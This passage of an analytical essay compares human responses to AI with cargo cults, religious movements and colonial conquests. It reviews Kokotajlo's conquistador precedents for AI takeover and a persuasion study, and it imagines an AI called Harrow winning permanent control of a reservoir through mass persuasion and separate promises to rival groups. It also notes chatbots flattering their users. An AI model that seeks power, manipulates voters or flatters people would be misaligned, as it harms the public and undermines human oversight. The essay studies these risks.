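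Some cases of AI psychosis involve people with no psychiatric history, according to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), but a vulnerability can go unnoticed until something triggers it. The wider literature can't yet settle whether these people were already vulnerable. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

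### Robotheism

Robotheism is a new religious movement whose followers believe they can awaken God in a chatbot. *Social (Cult)ure*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Link, describes followers who enter "sacred prompts" into chatbots, which then call them "spark bearers". Their church teaches that an Eternal Code underlies creation and that the divine can speak through machines as well as living things. Followers thus attribute divinity to the chatbot and believe they have been chosen. However, the article describes no prayers or offerings to the chatbot and gives no membership figures.

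The article is weak evidence of why people join. It says that followers are suffering from AI psychosis but offers no clinical evidence, and an unusual religious belief isn't necessarily an illness. It blames loneliness and a need for purpose more than bafflement at the technology. It also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that nobody can explain why a model chooses one answer over another. If not understanding a model were enough to make people revere it, we would expect some of the engineers to revere it too.

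### Hindu users who objected to artificial deities

For *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026), Das, Kundu and colleagues interviewed 15 Bangladeshi Hindus, ten men and five women, about AI in their religious lives. Many Hindus already see, address and imagine their gods through images, so they might seem especially likely to accept a deity that speaks through a screen. Participants welcomed some uses of AI. One man from outside the priestly Brahmin caste asked AI about scriptures that caste rules forbade him to touch. Another thought AI images could help people picture their chosen deity while meditating.

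The man who liked the images objected strongly when AI imitated the deity itself. He said that people earn an encounter with a god through years of discipline and devotion, so an app that claims Krishna will answer your questions "borders on blasphemy". Another participant had tried a chatbot based on the Bhagavad Gita, a scripture in which Krishna advises the warrior Arjuna. He found its answers confident but generic, and said the chatbot did not know him the way Krishna had known Arjuna. A third complained that AI videos in which the goddess Lakshmi threatens bad luck to viewers who don't share them "make deities seem petty".

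The participants had firm ideas about what a god's presence involves, and the software didn't match them. None of their objections depended on knowing how a language model works. The Kamano had likewise judged their white visitors by what they expected of spirits. How people respond to a machine they can't explain may therefore depend more on their existing beliefs about gods than on how well they understand the machine.

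Fifteen interviews can show that religious people sometimes refuse to treat AI as divine, but they cannot show how many would refuse. The researchers recruited practising Hindus who already knew something about AI, partly through their own social networks. They say their findings are not meant to be generalized.

One interview also suggests that realism can affect people who aren't deceived. A 31-year-old man used to laugh with his friends at invented Krishna quotations on Instagram. AI videos now show Krishna speaking with a lifelike face and voice, and although the man knows the words are not from the Gita, he is uncomfortable laughing because it "feels like you are laughing at the deity".

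## Arguments from these cases to superhuman AI

Writers have used religion and conquest to predict how people would treat a system that outperforms them at nearly all intellectual work, because studies of today's chatbots can't show this. Tevfik Uyar expects people to see a superintelligence as infallible, like a god. Kevin Kelly thinks the people waiting for superhuman AI are like a cargo cult. Daniel Kokotajlo takes the Spanish and Portuguese conquests as evidence that an AI could seize power with only a modest advantage.

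### Uyar's prediction that people would think an AI infallible

Uyar compares a superintelligence with a god, which believers often describe as all-powerful, all-knowing and present everywhere. A superintelligence would have enormous computing power, access to vast amounts of information, and a connection to almost everyone through the internet. He claims that people might regard it with similar awe, not that it would be a god. He calls the result a "technocratic theocracy", in which scientific experts stand between the public and a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. He argues for some of the steps leading to this outcome and assumes others.

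| Step | Support that Uyar offers |
|---|---|
| The system's abilities resemble a god's | Argued, by comparing the attributes one by one |
| People come to believe that it is always right | Argued for arithmetic, assumed for moral decisions |
| Each success brings it more authority, which strengthens the belief | Assumed, with imagined famines, pandemics and wars |
| Politicians hand over hard decisions | Assumed, though he suggests a motive, which is to avoid blame |
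| People lose the ability to judge for themselves | Assumed |

Uyar's example from arithmetic is the pocket calculator. People accept its answer to a long multiplication without checking, even if they have no idea who made it. They do this because calculators are reliable, and nobody thinks a calculator is divine, so the example supports unquestioning trust but not reverence. His argument depends on people extending this trust to moral questions, such as whether to obey an AI that names a hundred people to kill tomorrow for the good of future generations. He writes that people would "undoubtedly" be devoted to a "feeding god", yet elsewhere he expects their reactions to a deadly decision to vary widely.

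He also says that his comparison "is not about worship", so the fact that few villagers prayed to Europeans doesn't weaken his argument. But the Melanesian cases are a problem for his claim that people would trust a system because nobody could explain it. In Madang and Manus, people couldn't see how Europeans got their goods, and many concluded that Europeans were hiding something. People might be similarly suspicious of an AI that nobody could explain.

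Uyar proposes teaching critical thinking, being open about how AI systems work, and preventing any one company from owning the technology, but he doubts these measures would be enough. Yali's experience suggests that openness has limits, since he saw Australian factories for himself and still thought a hidden ritual was possible.

### Kelly's charge that superhuman AI is a cargo cult

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that the expectation of superhuman AI is closer to religion than to science. He thinks it depends on five assumptions: that AI is already getting smarter exponentially, that it will become general-purpose, that silicon can reproduce human intelligence, that intelligence has no limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He replies that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and that every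 design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't match specialists. He also argues that reproducing human thought in another material would cost too much, and he doubts that intelligence is unlimited, because nothing else in the physical world is infinite. Finally, he argues that a superintelligence couldn't cure cancer by thinking alone, because experiments on living cells take time.

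Kelly's last example is from the Pacific. He says that people on isolated islands in Micronesia first met outsiders during the Second World War, when "alien gods" flew over and dropped food and goods, and that many islanders are still praying for their return. This doesn't fit the movements that anthropologists have studied most closely. Those at Vailala and on Tanna began before American troops arrived, among people who already knew Europeans, and their followers looked to the dead or to a spirit rather than to pilots. Kelly's account better fits some of John Frum's present followers, who may well still be waiting for cargo.

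Even an accurate comparison wouldn't show that superhuman AI is impossible, because people can hold a belief for religious reasons and still be right. The Tannese policeman who looked to America for help before Pearl Harbor made a lucky guess of this kind. Kelly's argument therefore depends on his premises about AI.

Progress since 2017 has almost completely overtaken Kelly's premise that none of the new artificial minds would be general-purpose. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that such systems could beat human specialists at changing people's minds. Kelly's claim that AI performance was not growing exponentially is also out of date on some measures, such as the length of the programming tasks a system can complete.

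Kelly's other objections have held up better. Nobody has shown that intelligence is unlimited, although a system could outperform people even if it had limits. Experiments on living cells still take time, which matters more for medicine than for mathematics or persuasion. Kelly also expected AI to beat people at many particular tasks, so its successes would contradict his view only if they came to cover nearly all intellectual work. He admitted that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI was greater than zero.

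### Conquest as a model of AI takeover

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that an AI might not need godlike technology to take over the world. Besides Cortés, he discusses Francisco Pizarro, who reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor in an ambush. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who in 1506 helped the Portuguese king plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and by 1513 had carried out the plan. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

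Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology combined with skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks the conquerors gained from experience. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. Worship plays no part in his explanation, and he denies that the conquered peoples regarded Cortés or Pizarro as gods, but concedes that the idea "did float around the Aztecs for a bit". This is a fair summary of the evidence from Mexico, though Martínez Baracs and Olivier would dispute his claim that there is a consensus.

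In a follow-up talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called military takeover "a diplomatic process" in which a conqueror uses each victory to win allies for the next battle. Cortés depended heavily on such allies. By the talk's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors fought on his side in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. A commenter on the talk added that these warriors came from rival peoples who were looking for allies. Others, such as the Tlaxcalans, joined Cortés out of fear.

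The model therefore depends on local people with grievances, ambitions or fears, and a newcomer who can make use of them. Kokotajlo applies it to AI by imagining a conflict between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. The side with advisers wins, and the advisers "somehow" end up as the real rulers. The conquests only partly explain how advisers could become rulers. The Spaniards came to dominate their allies by breaking treaties with them, while ships kept bringing more Spaniards. An AI would need some other way to make its human allies keep obeying once they had won.

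Matthew Barnett and others objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. If smallpox had already crippled a society, its defeat doesn't show that a small advantage in technology and skill is enough to conquer one. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. He is right that disease can't explain everything. Cortés had captured Moctezuma before smallpox spread, and plague played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso took ports rather than whole empires, and Tenochtitlan fell only after the epidemic, so the caveat still seems sensible.

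Kokotajlo also chose cases in which the conquest succeeded. When someone asked about conquistadors who had failed, he mentioned perhaps a dozen expeditions that found little and starved, and said he didn't know the full answer. His cases, like Subin's catalogue of accidental gods, can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. Three cases are enough to support his claim, which is only that such conquests are "occasionally possible".

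Later writers have drawn other comparisons between AI and the conquest of Mexico, which don't require anyone to worship the newcomer. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* acknowledges that its comparison assumes that humans fail to align AI with their aims, and that several AIs compete, some of which foresee that they will lose ground to the others. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describes Aztecs confidently awaiting the Spaniards, to explain that an AI might have ways to kill us that we don't yet understand. The real Moctezuma was less confident, since he tried to keep the Spaniards away.

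### How well current AI systems persuade people

Kokotajlo thought an AI would need only about as large an advantage in cunning as Cortés had over his opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues have since measured one part of such an advantage. In four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with a person or an AI, without being told which. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

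The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to collect for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

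The AI seems to have won by writing more. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. None of this required participants to be in awe of the AI, and they had little reason to revere a partner who, for all they knew, was another person.

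Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders had no detectable effect. The effect on donations had disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers caution that people may still respond better to someone they know and trust. The prophets in Melanesia were often known and trusted by the people they persuaded.

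### How an AI differs from the newcomers in these cases

Engineers build AI inside the society that uses it, and the public usually meets weaker versions first. The Kamano wondered whether Leahy and Dwyer had come from the land of the dead, but nobody has to wonder that about AI. Its known origin and gradual arrival make the mistakes of first contact less likely, but they don't rule out devotion. Robotheists believe the divine can speak through chatbots, though they presumably know that companies build them.

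AI can also speak to people in their own language. Cook's officers knew few Hawaiian words, and Cortés relied on interpreters, so neither Cook nor Cortés could easily find out what people thought he was. An AI could immediately correct a user's mistaken belief about what it is, or deliberately encourage that belief. The user would have fewer ways to check, though. Highlanders changed their minds after studying the visitors' food scraps and latrines, but an AI has no body to inspect. The nearest equivalent would be catching it making things up, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were very bad at this. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims the partner had made. A mistaken belief about an AI might therefore last longer than most of the beliefs that Willis recorded in the Highlands.

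A capable AI could supply medicines, designs or money. The historical cases give little guidance on what would happen then, because the cargo that prophets promised never came. The wartime American bases are perhaps the closest comparison, because they did provide goods and wages. But the people on Tanna who admired America for this still ignored an American officer, Major Patten, so their admiration did not make them obey him.

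An AI, or the company that trains it, could also encourage devotion or refuse it. Miklouho-Maclay let people think he was more than human because it kept him safe. Haile Selassie asked his worshippers to stop, and they took this as further proof that he was divine. Training an AI to deny being divine therefore may not convince committed believers. It might work better on undecided people, because the AI could repeat the denial in every conversation and answer their questions. Today's chatbots often encourage devotion instead, by flattering their users.

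Finally, people can question an AI directly, without going through a prophet. People on Tanna could not ask John Frum whether a prophet spoke for him. They could ask an AI, though it might give different people different answers, and somebody would still control what it said. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Such a company would have power similar to a prophet's, but over far more people.

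### A reservoir and two ways of recruiting

Both versions of the scenario below are inferences, because neither the historical cases nor the persuasion experiments show whether people would become followers of an AI. A town of 40,000 people is about to vote on whether to give a superhuman AI called Harrow permanent control of the town's reservoir. Farmers in the hills have complained for years that the town takes too much water.

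In one version, Harrow answers questions but doesn't approach anyone. A retired engineer named Ruth tells the farmers that Harrow has promised them a fair share, and they begin to follow her. If they behaved like John Frum's followers, rivals would soon claim to have other messages from Harrow, as happened after the meetings at Green Point. The farmers might also become devoted to Ruth rather than to Harrow, as people in Madang and Manus did to Yali and Paliau. She would have great freedom to say what Harrow wanted, just as Isaac Wan could redefine America.

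The farmers could ask Harrow whether it had made the promise. If it said no, some would probably leave Ruth. But islanders trusted their own leaders over American officers, so Ruth's closest followers might likewise believe her and decide that the company had forced Harrow to lie. Harrow would gain the reservoir only if Ruth and her rivals, who all claimed to speak for it, happened to want what it wanted.

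In the other version, Ruth plays no part and Harrow writes to every resident. Suppose average support for the transfer starts at 45 on a 100-point scale. If residents responded like the participants in the experiments, one conversation would raise it to about 58, and within ten months it would fall back to about 47. These numbers are only illustrative, because many residents would refuse to talk for as long as the participants did, and a superhuman AI might persuade better than today's systems. One conversation per resident probably wouldn't give Harrow a lasting following, but Harrow might win a vote held the following week, and the transfer would be permanent. Some Titan likewise lost their canoes in the Noise on Manus, although it was brief.

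Harrow would be more likely to keep its supporters if it copied Cortés and offered each group something it wanted. It could promise the farmers more water and the town lower bills. The farmers could accept without any religious feeling, as the Tlaxcalans seem to have done. They could also withdraw, as many of Cortés's allies did for a time. Harrow could make its promises in thousands of private conversations at once, which Cortés could not do. But if it promised the same water to the hills and the town, it might lose both groups as soon as neighbours compared their messages.
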